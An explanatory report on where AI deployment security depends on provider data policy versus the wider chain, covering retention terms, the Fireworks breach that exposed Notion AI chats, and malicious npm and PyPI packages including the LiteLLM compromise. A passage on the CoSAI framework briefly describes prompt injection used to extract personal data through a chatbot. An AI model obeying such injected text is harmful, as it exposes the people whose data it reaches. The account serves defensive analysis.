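# Does the security of AI deployments depend on the whole dependency chain or on the provider's policy?

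## What an AI deployment depends on

An AI deployment is software that sends text, files or images to an AI model and uses the answer. Many organisations use a model that another company, the provider, runs for them. The provider may be OpenAI, Anthropic or a firm that hosts open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). The deployer is the organisation that builds on the model or uses a finished AI product.

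A deployment also depends on parties other than these two: outside programmers who wrote much of the software, hosting companies that run the servers, vendors that store the logs, and contractors who hold passwords. They belong to the dependency chain, which is everything outside the deployer's own code that can read its data or change its system. Buyers of AI tend to look first at the provider's policy, meaning what the provider promises about how long it keeps data, whether it trains on the data, who may look at it, and which certificates the provider holds. How much of a deployment's security depends on that policy, and how much on the rest of the chain?

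Buyers begin with the policy because the provider is the unfamiliar party, its terms are public, and a lawyer can compare them with a competitor's. One difference in terms became news in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had introduced 30 days of data retention for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse while keeping zero data retention, its commitment not to store prompts or answers after serving a request. Anthropic wrote that it expected its own rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, which suggests that customers read these terms. It has since announced a softer version.

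Customers also care about the provider's terms. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the chief information security officer of the software company Glean says OpenAI's no-training commitment and zero data retention gave his firm the confidence to build on the models. OpenAI names Glean among the companies that shaped its new system, so this is partly a testimonial. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly advises finding out how the model's provider or host stores, processes, shares and uses what you enter.

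### One request from end to end

Marlow is an imaginary furniture retailer whose support staff use an AI assistant to draft replies to customers. This set-up is ordinary. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes nearly the same one as an example of building on someone else's model, with a support chatbot that combines a company's own data with Anthropic's Claude model. A Marlow employee pastes in an angry email about a refund and asks for a reply.

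At this point the text is in her browser, on a laptop that Marlow manages. She logged in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a user or a program. Marlow's rules govern all of this. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the customer remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and identities in every form of cloud service.

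The email goes to Marlow's web application, which runs on servers rented from a cloud company. The application looks up the customer's name, address and past orders and adds them to the email with some instructions, so the prompt sent to the model contains much more than the employee typed. To do this, the application needs its own credentials, including a database password, a key for the model service and perhaps another for the email system. Marlow must decide beforehand what the application may fetch and for whom because, as AWS points out, a model does not apply access controls to the data in its prompt. The cloud company's terms cover the underlying machines.

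Marlow's programmers wrote only part of this application. The rest consists of packages, ready-made code that other people publish for common jobs such as handling a web request or calling a model. Software installs packages from public stores called package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages need other packages, so a developer who asks for a handful gets hundreds, according to the programming site Arrange Act Assert. The additional packages, installed because another package needs them, are called transitive dependencies.

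Package authors normally receive no customer data and hold none of Marlow's keys, but their code runs inside the application with the application's privileges. The threat model for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on many servers, treats installed packages as trusted code that "inherits all the privileges of the execution user", as quoted in NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*. A harmful package can therefore read the customer records and the database password. Hardly any rules apply to these authors. Marlow has a licence from each one, usually disclaiming liability, and no contract about data.

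Packages get into the application through the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes the software each time a programmer changes it. Customer emails do not normally pass through the pipeline, but its credentials allow it to replace the running application, and anyone who holds them can reach whatever the application can reach. Marlow sets the rules for the pipeline, which is also subject to the hosting company's terms.

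The outgoing prompt passes through an AI gateway, software that routes requests to many model providers and therefore stores keys for all of them. Marlow's rules apply if it runs the gateway itself, but if it rents the gateway, the vendor can read the prompt and the vendor's terms apply.

The provider's policy begins to apply only now, when the prompt reaches the provider. If the provider is OpenAI, its systems hold the full text while the model processes it, and for longer if the terms allow. In its data processing addendum, the contract it uses for personal data, OpenAI agrees to process the data only on the customer's instructions, to maintain "reasonable and appropriate" security measures and to report a breach without undue delay. The customer is responsible under the addendum for certain configurations, including retention periods.

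If Marlow had reached its model through a cloud host, two sets of terms would apply. AWS tells customers to check both, but they can be hard to reconcile. Securosis, a security research firm, described a case from June 2026 involving Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many companies. Until then, Bedrock had kept prompts away from the companies that made the models, but to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers had to agree to share prompts and answers with Anthropic. AWS wrote that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote on its support page that the retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thought both might be true, if Anthropic's reviewers read the data in place.

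Providers have suppliers as well. A subprocessor is a company that a vendor uses to handle its customers' data, and OpenAI's list, updated on 9 July 2026, names 19 outside its own corporate group. Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras supply cloud infrastructure. Others warehouse data, authenticate users, answer support requests or review content that OpenAI's models have flagged. The support firms receive only what a customer chooses to share in a support case. For customers who call the model from their own software, zero data retention removes three companies from the list, but none of the six that supply infrastructure.

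Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* describes a similar arrangement, in which several cloud companies process customer data. By default, traffic may go to the US, Europe, Asia or Australia, but data is stored in the US. These companies have subprocessors of their own. Google Cloud, for example, lists outside firms for work such as technical support and data labelling.

Marlow is OpenAI's customer and has no contract with the subprocessors on OpenAI's list. It relies on OpenAI, which agrees to hold each subprocessor to obligations comparable to its own and remains liable for their failures, within the liability limits of the main agreement. If OpenAI adds a subprocessor, Marlow has 30 days to object. If they can't find a solution, either company may end the contract.

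The answer then returns along the prompt's route, leaving copies on the way. Marlow's application probably saves the conversation so that a colleague can continue it, and the gateway may log it. Companies on Bedrock can log model calls to storage in their own AWS accounts, and AWS's *Layer 3*, a guide to securing AI platforms, refers them to instructions for doing so. OpenAI may delete the exchange as soon as it has served the request, while Marlow may keep it for years. Marlow's retention rules, if it has any, apply to those copies, and every administrator, backup service and monitoring vendor that holds a key to the storage can access them.

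The provider's policy governs the provider and, through contracts, its subprocessors. The number of places text passes through outside the policy doesn't measure risk, because some of them may be very safe and the provider itself handles text from many customers at once.

### Promise, control and evidence

A promise is a commitment about what someone will or will not do with data. A technical control is a mechanism that carries out the promise, such as encryption or automatic deletion. Evidence, such as an audit report, a test result or a log, lets an outsider conclude that the control exists and works. Vendors' security pages tend not to distinguish between the three.

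OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls zero data retention "a clear promise". "Promise" is accurate, because OpenAI's computers handle the text and OpenAI commits to not keeping it. The same announcement describes a storage option, then in development, in which the customer holds the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. That is a control, because an employee without the key cannot read the stored text, whatever the policy is. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* already lists customer-controlled keys as a feature.

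OpenAI designed its new misuse-detection system to find patterns across many requests without any of its staff reading them. The Next Web observed at the time of the preview that nobody outside the company could check this until OpenAI published the technical details. An analyst at Greyhound Research similarly said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design was feasible but difficult to verify. OpenAI offers more evidence for its established business products. It reports an evaluation by an independent auditor and lists SOC 2 Type 2, a report in which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of time. Customers may also audit OpenAI under the addendum, at their own expense, at most once a year and only as far as data-protection law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead.

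A provider can make a promise in good faith and still implement the control badly. It can also run a good control that it never promised, then drop it next quarter. Evidence covers only what the auditor examined, so a clean report on OpenAI's servers is not evidence about Marlow's gateway. A promise binds only the party that makes it, so it does not bind someone who has stolen a key.

### Who secures which layer

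Long before they sold language models, cloud companies divided security duties with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings and hardware up to the software that splits one machine among many customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers its data, applications, permissions and settings. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine must patch the operating system, whereas with managed storage AWS runs the underlying system and the customer still sets the permissions. Customers are also responsible for the software they install on a rented machine, including Marlow's hundreds of packages. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* likewise makes AWS responsible for incidents in Bedrock itself and customers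 responsible for those on their own side.

The AI versions keep this structure and add to it. Microsoft separates the AI platform (the model and what it runs on), the application around it, and usage (what people do with it). It recommends that customers start with a finished product such as Copilot, because Microsoft then handles most of the technical work. AWS's scoping matrix sorts projects into five scopes by how much the organisation owns, from staff using a public chatbot to a company training its own model. Marlow falls in the middle, at Scope 3.

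AWS's AI Security Framework (2026) also traces a malicious request through ten controls, from checking the user's identity to watching for unusual database queries. All ten use AWS products, so the framework is partly marketing. But the customer must switch on or configure most of them, and none is a term in a model provider's contract.

The most detailed adaptation is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. It has five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, model provider) and a principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, which could apply to Marlow, someone uses prompt injection (text that overrides a chatbot's instructions) to extract personal data from a database connected to a customer-facing chatbot. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable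 for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's developer is responsible for the filters and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents. Marlow is both developer and deployer, so it would have both sets of duties.

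The principle of one accountable party fits poorly with CoSAI's own summary matrix. The matrix marks most layers of managed AI services as shared, and for rented infrastructure it marks the same layers as both customer-owned and provider-managed. Someone who maintains a small package in their spare time fits none of the framework's eight roles comfortably. CoSAI asks for evidence for each duty, including written policies, logs, tests and outside attestations, but it leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts.

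ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, regards the cloud model as a highly relevant blueprint for AI. Securosis accepts that the customer owns the configuration but is more critical of how the model works in practice. It complained that AWS released Bedrock's data-sharing setting without warning and before publishing guidance on how to block it, so anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole account before the security team had heard of the setting. If so, a credential on the customer's side can change which data terms apply, which makes the provider's policy harder to separate from the dependency chain than the diagrams suggest.

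### The two claims

None of the shared-responsibility documents supports, as a general rule, the strong claim that provider policy largely settles data security. On this view, the deployer's data is mostly safe if the provider does not train on it, does not keep it and has passed its audits. Few people would defend the claim explicitly, but buyers act on it when they study the provider's terms and little else. It has some merit, because nobody can later steal from the provider what the provider did not keep, and when a company's staff only use a finished chat product, the provider runs most of the layers.

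The rival claim is that any link in the chain can defeat the provider's policy. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, survey attacks on web applications that use language models and warn against analysing such weaknesses only at the level of the model. One example involves embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text for search. An eavesdropper on the search queries can reconstruct personal data from them, a failure the survey attributes to how the interface, embedding model, database, retrieval service and application logic interact. Chuvakin (2025) of Google Cloud, in *Same same but also different*, writes that even the most self-reliant organisation will always have dependencies. He is mainly concerned with the origins of models and datasets, so his article is better evidence that the links exist than of how much of the harm they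 cause.

As it stands, the rival claim is also rather easy to satisfy, because it requires only that any link *can* fail. That could be true even if most losses came from one or two links, or if a typical failure exposed only a test account. The claim becomes interesting only with evidence, for each link, that attackers have used it to take something that mattered and that a stricter provider policy would not have stopped them.

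## What a provider's promises cover

A provider's policy consists of separate commitments, and a customer can have some without the others. For example, a provider may promise never to train on a customer's text but still keep it for a month, or it may delete every prompt immediately but still hold a file the customer uploaded last year. Whether a provider "has zero data retention" therefore depends on the feature, the model, and sometimes a setting in the customer's own account.

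### Retention, training and staff access

When a customer's software calls a model through OpenAI's API (its interface for other programs), OpenAI may store abuse monitoring logs and application state. It uses the logs to help catch people who break its usage rules. The logs can include prompts and answers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data a feature must save to work, such as a conversation the user will resume later. OpenAI keeps much of this data until the customer deletes it.

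Zero data retention changes these defaults, but customers must apply for it and be approved by OpenAI. OpenAI then leaves their content out of the abuse logs, and its main text interfaces ignore any instruction to save an exchange. Customers can turn it on for the whole organisation or for individual projects, and can turn it off for a single project. A signed agreement therefore doesn't establish whether a particular application has zero data retention, so somebody has to check the settings.

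Providers make separate promises about training. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in. Google commits in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* not to train on customers' data without their permission or instruction. These promises are useful because models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them to strangers, but the promises don't protect logs from theft.

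The rules on staff access vary with the retention arrangement. Under zero data retention, OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot review customer content. But it may, after written notice, withdraw the arrangement from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. Its staff may then read whatever its automatic classifiers flag. In a milder variant, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs and rules out human review unless the law requires it. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can open the data it retains from its strongest models, and that it logs every access in a tamper-proof record.

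Courts can override a retention period. In May 2025 the judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order applied to ordinary API customers, but OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had no logs of theirs to preserve.

### What zero data retention leaves out

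Most of the exceptions follow from how the features work. In a batch job, for example, the customer submits a large set of requests as a file for the provider to process later. The provider has to store the file until it is processed and the results until the customer collects them. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* excludes batch files, uploaded files, conversations and agents because these services must store data to work. Anthropic warns that certain batch calls may override a customer's zero data retention, and Google tells Gemini API users to delete their uploaded files manually if they want nothing retained.

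| Provider | What it may store despite zero data retention | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uploaded files, batch jobs, saved conversations, searchable document stores | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI | Images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review |
| Anthropic | Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | Cached data from "structured outputs" (answers in a fixed format) | Up to 24 hours |
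| Google (Gemini API) | Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Google (Gemini API) | Material the customer chooses to cache | Until an expiry time the customer sets |

The three companies differ less than their publicity suggests. With the right approvals and settings, any of them will store almost nothing for a customer who only sends prompts and reads answers. If the customer uploads a document library, all three keep it, and the customer is responsible for deleting it. Deletion can also take time. OpenAI, for example, removes objects from its older Assistants interface 30 days after the customer deletes them.

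People can also send data outside the arrangement without noticing. Anthropic's zero data retention does not normally cover Workbench, the web page where developers try out prompts. An engineer at Marlow might paste a customer's email there to find out why the assistant answered it badly. That copy would be subject to different rules from the one sent through the application.

The terms can change for existing customers too. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied even to organisations that already had zero data retention, including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Other models kept the old terms, so customers could avoid the change by not using the new models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by 2 September Anthropic was backing away from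 the rule after enterprises objected. The title is slightly premature, because Anthropic is introducing the replacement in phases from autumn 2026. The replacement lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. Anthropic has told some organisations that they may use its Fable models with zero data retention in the meantime, but the standard rules apply to the rest.

Whose terms apply depends on how a customer buys the model. Claude is available through Amazon on both "Claude Platform on AWS" and Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic handles customers' data on Claude Platform on AWS, while the cloud provider handles it on Bedrock. A customer who buys through Bedrock therefore can't rely on the retention terms on Anthropic's page.

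### What the promises achieve

For the data they cover, these terms can greatly reduce what an intruder could steal from the provider. Suppose Marlow sends its provider 1,000 customer emails a day. With 30-day retention, the provider holds about 30,000 of them, and an intruder who gets into the log store for an hour can copy them all. With zero data retention, the log store is empty, so the intruder can take only the emails that pass through during the break-in, and only by reading them from the memory of running machines, which is usually harder than copying files. If Marlow sends the emails as batch files and never deletes them, the provider has 365,000 after a year.

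The length of retention determines how old the data a thief steals can be. This is the best argument for studying a provider's policy, and it holds even if customers don't trust the provider's defences. But it requires the provider to really store nothing, which customers can't check.

### What the auditors test

Certificates are supposed to fill that gap. The best known is SOC 2, a reporting standard from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The company describes its system and controls, and an outside accounting firm tests them against the institute's criteria. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 2 report, the auditors take samples from a period of several months. They might pick 25 employees who left and check whether the company closed their accounts on time, or pick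 some software changes and look for evidence that a second person reviewed each one.

A good audit report is evidence that the company runs its routines with some discipline. It also lists the tests that failed, which a buyer who asks only for the certificate won't see. But the company decides what counts as part of the system, and it can easily leave out the controls of a supplier such as a hosting firm. The auditors then test only how the company supervises that supplier.

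SOC 2 does not specifically test for zero data retention. LiveKit, which sells infrastructure for AI applications and promises zero data retention, tells its customers that the term "is not a certification or a standard test". SOC 2's confidentiality criteria cover data disposal, so an auditor could examine deletion if the company included it in the audit's scope. Even then, the auditor would sample general controls, and nobody would normally check whether one customer's files on one interface were deleted when that customer's contract required it.

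### Fireworks and Notion

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). One of them was Notion, which makes software for shared documents and databases with a built-in assistant, Notion AI. Notion used Fireworks to run some of the models in its product and to classify saved chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how their staff use AI (Notion, 2026). An employee of a Notion customer who typed a question into Notion AI had no dealings with Fireworks and had probably never heard of it.

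Intruders broke into Fireworks twice in 2026, and the second break-in was part of a wave of attacks on AI development platforms that October. *Notion AIのチャット記録、委託先Fireworks AIへの不正アクセスで流出 認証情報の変更求める* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest chronology, covering both Notion's own timeline and Fireworks's findings of 17 November. The table combines it with Notion's advisory and with 杨's account of Fireworks's earlier bulletins in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026).

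| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August to 7 October | Using stolen Fireworks credentials and a flaw in one of its services, an intruder reaches some customers' secrets, model files and datasets |
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks development machines has a security incident |
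| 24 October | The intruder gets from there into the development machines, and later into some production systems |
| 30 October | The second intrusion ends |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that someone has taken a small set of data, which turns out to be synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion cuts its connections to Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
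| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have taken customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data they took |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers, and Fireworks publishes a wider bulletin |
| 11 November | Notion disables the Notion API keys it has found in the chats |
| 12 November | Notion reports other companies' keys to the companies that issued them |
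| 17 November | Fireworks announces that there were two separate intrusions |

Fireworks reported more damage with each update. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the company said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' datasets or models. By 9 November, its list of affected data included billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. By 17 November, the list included the account and billing information of every account created before 30 October. Investigations often uncover more damage as they continue, but a customer reassured by the first bulletin would have been reassured too soon.

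Fireworks has not said which intrusion exposed Notion's chats, and its bulletins do not mention Notion. The second intrusion is much more likely. Fireworks alerted Notion three days after it ended, and when Fireworks disclosed that breach, a spokesperson named Notion as one of the affected customers, according to a Bloomberg story republished as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Bloomberg's source mentioned tens of thousands of files, some of them containing customer data.

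The chats came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. They contained the full text of users' messages and the assistant's answers, including any passages it had quoted from users' documents. Notion called the chats "unattributable" because no labels showed who had written them or in which workspace. It later narrowed this claim to the vast majority of affected workspaces. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that missing labels are little reassurance if the chat itself contained a client's name or a password. The keys that Notion found on 11 and 12 November show that people do paste such things into chats.

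Notion said that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain Notion's data. But Notion's help page, quoted by Cornelißen, says its investigation found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (an endpoint is an address at which software calls a service). Notion deleted the data on 4 November, after the intruders had copied it.

### Fireworks's side

Fireworks said in its 9 November bulletin that its inference service (which runs models on customers' prompts), its Training SDK and its Nexus product keep nothing by default. It also said it had no evidence that prompts or answers had been stolen from them. This and Notion's account could both be true, despite appearing to conflict, if the chats were in a part of Fireworks that stores files.

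In EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, explains that batch processing, unlike individual requests, relies on files and so needs storage. Fireworks has an account-wide setting for zero data retention that blocks batch jobs and uploads. It is off by default, and turning it on does not erase files the customer uploaded earlier. The customer must delete those files, and Fireworks says it keeps no copies after that. Qiao added that OpenAI, Amazon and Google treat batch files similarly. She is right about OpenAI, whose terms exclude batch jobs from zero data retention.

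Fireworks's bulletins don't explain why the data was there. The simplest explanation is that Notion's chats were in batch files that nobody had deleted, since classifying saved chats is typical batch work, but there is too little public evidence to call this a best guess.

The current version of Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention* names the batch interface as an exception. It also names the Responses API, which saves conversations for up to 30 days unless the developer opts out in each request. An older version, Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention*, began by saying that Fireworks "has Zero Data Retention by default". It mentioned the Responses API and some advanced opt-in features, but not batch jobs, and said that all other services followed the policy. Neither version is dated, so the batch exception may have been added before or after the break-in. The general promise was in force that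 summer. On 12 August, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded zero data retention for open models among the commitments in Fireworks's privacy policy.

A reader of the older version could reasonably have concluded that Fireworks kept no batch data. An engineer could also reasonably have assumed that the service had to store an uploaded file somewhere to process it. This ambiguity is a good reason to address the storage of batch data explicitly in the contract.

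### Three different failures

Notion's own promise of zero data retention for enterprise customers did not cover the feature. It applies only to the requests Notion sends to outside model companies, and it excludes chat history and Insights, which need saved chats to work. An administrator who read "zero data retention" in the contract would have been wrong to conclude that no copies of the chats existed. Notion's help pages explain these limits.

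The other broken link was between Notion and Fireworks. If Notion's account of the contract is right, Fireworks promised what Notion needed but did not do it. Reading the terms would not have exposed this. Only a check could have, such as looking at what files the account held. Notion now plans to audit its important vendors, including those that run models for it, to see whether they keep to such terms. The account-wide setting would have protected Notion better than an audit, because it rejects jobs that store data. If it had been available and switched on when Notion built Insights, the engineers who wrote the batch job would have seen it fail. If the contract turns out to have excluded batch files, this is another case of a promise that did not cover the feature.

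A break-in can also happen at a company that the victims did not choose. Notion's customers chose Notion, which chose Fireworks, which chose the cloud company where the second intrusion began. Notion's terms could not improve that cloud company's defences. A milder case affected OpenAI's customers in 2025, when an intruder broke into Mixpanel, a firm that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. According to OpenAI's notice to the people affected, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the intruder got details such as names and email addresses, but no prompts. Mixpanel had no part in running the models, so a buyer tracing the path of a prompt would not have found it.

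The case is mixed evidence about provider policy. The intruders could steal the chats because someone had kept them. If Fireworks and Notion had both enforced a no-retention promise, there would have been no stored chats to steal. Although the first intrusion lasted two months and the second reached production systems, Fireworks found no sign that anyone had taken prompts from the services that store nothing. That is the company's own finding, made with help from investigators at the security firm Palo Alto Networks. If it is correct, most of Fireworks's customers benefited from the mechanism that the policy describes. But the intruders also took billing records and customers' stored secrets, which zero data retention was never meant to cover.

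### Who is liable, and when the customer hears

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the customers in such a chain some rights. Under it, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If Marlow kept customer notes in Notion, Marlow would normally be the controller, Notion its processor and Fireworks a subprocessor.

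Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of proper protection. It also requires much of what OpenAI's addendum says about subprocessors. The controller must authorise them in writing, at least in general terms with a chance to object. The original processor must bind them to the same data-protection obligations and remains fully liable to the controller for their failures. Notion's statement that its own systems were not breached is accurate, but it would not release Notion from responsibility for Fireworks's failures.

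Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor has no fixed deadline but must tell the controller "without undue delay", and European regulators treat the controller as aware once the processor has told it. Cornelißen advises affected companies to assess their own duty to report, and notes that Notion did not mention reports to authorities.

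The 72-hour reporting period therefore starts late when the chain is long. The incident at the cloud company occurred on 23 October. News of it passed through Fireworks and then Notion before reaching customers on 9 November, 17 days later. A customer who reported to the authority the next morning would still have met the deadline.

Liability can help before a breach, because a company that expects to pay for its vendors' mistakes has a reason to check on them. After the data is stolen, liability can only provide compensation. Contracts often cap the amount, and a customer may struggle to prove their financial loss from a leaked conversation. Compensation also doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen information. A Notion key that someone had pasted into a chat could still open that person's workspace until Notion disabled it on 11 November. If the second intruder took the key, that was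 at least 12 days after the theft.

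## Software packages from npm and PyPI

The intruders who took Notion's chats had to break into Fireworks first. An attacker who takes over a popular package can skip that step, because its users install the harmful code themselves.

### How a package gets to act

Marlow's programmers keep a list of the packages their application needs, with a rule for which versions of each are acceptable. A rule may name one exact version, set a minimum, or allow any version. When the build pipeline assembles the application, an installer reads the list, checks the registry for available versions, and normally picks the newest one that fits. A rule such as "version 1.80 or later" can therefore let in code written after the rule was set. Each package has its own list of packages it needs, so the installer repeats the process for those packages, and then for the packages they need.

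The installer then downloads the files and can compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash in the registry. This catches damage or tampering during the download, but not a harmful file uploaded with the real owner's credentials, because the registry lists the hash of whatever it received.

Some packages run code during installation. An npm package, for example, can include an install script. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component, but attackers have used them so often that some teams block them. Most packages run their code later, when an application imports them. In August 2026, SC Media published a brief on nearly 800 malicious npm packages that came with instructions to import them in the ordinary way, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped them.

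A malicious Python package can also run code even if the application never loads it. The package can add a startup file, and Python executes certain lines in that file every time it starts, whatever program it is running.

In each case the code runs inside a program that Marlow started, under an account that Marlow gave it. The operating system checks what the account may do, not who wrote each line, so a package for formatting dates can read the same files as Marlow's own code. It can also read the environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and which many companies use to store keys. What the package can steal depends on where it runs. A developer's laptop may hold personal login keys, a build pipeline usually holds credentials for publishing software, and a live server has the customer database.

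### How many strangers an application trusts

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers (the people who can publish new versions). It also found that a small number of well-connected maintainer accounts could affect large parts of the registry. These figures are seven years old and cover only JavaScript.

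LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programmers one way to call more than 100 model services, and it can also run as an AI gateway. After attackers published malicious releases of it in March 2026, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly. Of these, 88% had version rules that would have accepted the malicious releases.

| Version rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Accepted the malicious releases? |
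|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum only | 1,388 | Yes |
| An upper limit that still allowed them | 383 | Yes |
| An upper limit that excluded them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

FutureSearch, an AI company, calls the 88% "unprotected", which is a little harsh. Maintainers of shared packages often leave the range wide on purpose, because two packages that require different exact versions of a third can't work together. An application can still protect itself with a lock file, which records the exact version of everything it uses. But the count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so more than 2,337 packages could have brought it in.

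### Known flaws in AI projects

Packages can also contain vulnerabilities, which are accidental mistakes in the code. An attacker may be able to exploit one if the application uses the faulty part and the attacker can reach it. A malicious release doesn't depend on either condition. Most research on AI projects measures vulnerabilities, so it's only indirect evidence about malicious releases.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. The study extracted the names of the 482 packages that the code loads and looked them up in a commercial database, which listed 890 vulnerabilities for them. Half of these vulnerabilities had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Three packages (TensorFlow,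 Django and Ansible) accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities.

The study's best-known figure is that 75.8% of the models included a vulnerable dependency. That is 25 of the 33 projects that had a file listing their dependencies, out of 52 projects in total. The method also tends to produce high numbers. If a project accepted a range of versions, the researchers counted it as vulnerable when any version in the range was, even though an installer would normally pick the newest. Exact versions avoid this problem, and 19.8% of those were vulnerable. The researchers say they measured exposure and did not check whether anyone could exploit the flaws. A model's research code, often several years old, may also be less secure than the software a company runs for its customers.

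Maintenance also seemed limited, as only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any changes that addressed vulnerabilities. Projects that updated a faulty package typically did so 11 days after a safe version came out.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, started from the vulnerabilities instead. They collected 295 security advisories mentioning language models or related tools that GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They excluded packages that had little to do with language models and drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the rest. Two people labeled each one using a standard list of risks to AI applications, and an advisory could have several labels. The most common label was "supply chain", with 44 advisories, followed by "excessive agency" (giving a model too much power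 to act) with 20 and prompt injection with 18.

The 44% figure is a share of the GitHub advisories sampled, not of all AI risk. Those advisories cover flaws in packages, so they would never include a break-in at a provider or a leaky log store. The "supply chain" label is also broad, and many of the 44 were ordinary programming errors in a third-party component, such as a missing login check. The study's finding of no new kinds of coding error specific to language models is more solid. AI projects have inherited the problems of other software, so the usual ways of finding and fixing them still apply.

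### The LiteLLM compromise

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. According to *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026), Trivy's project on GitHub had an automated process that ran code from outsiders with the project's privileges. Attackers used that process to steal an access token and take over the project.

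On 19 March 2026 the attackers published a harmful version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for Trivy's GitHub build service add-on to harmful code, as Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes. A project that requested an old version by one of those 76 labels would have received the attackers' code instead.

LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to check LiteLLM for security problems, and it installed whichever version of Trivy was newest. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two further weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy did not need these credentials but could read them, and the harmful version of Trivy sent them to the attackers, a group called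 TeamPCP.

The group uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing malicious.

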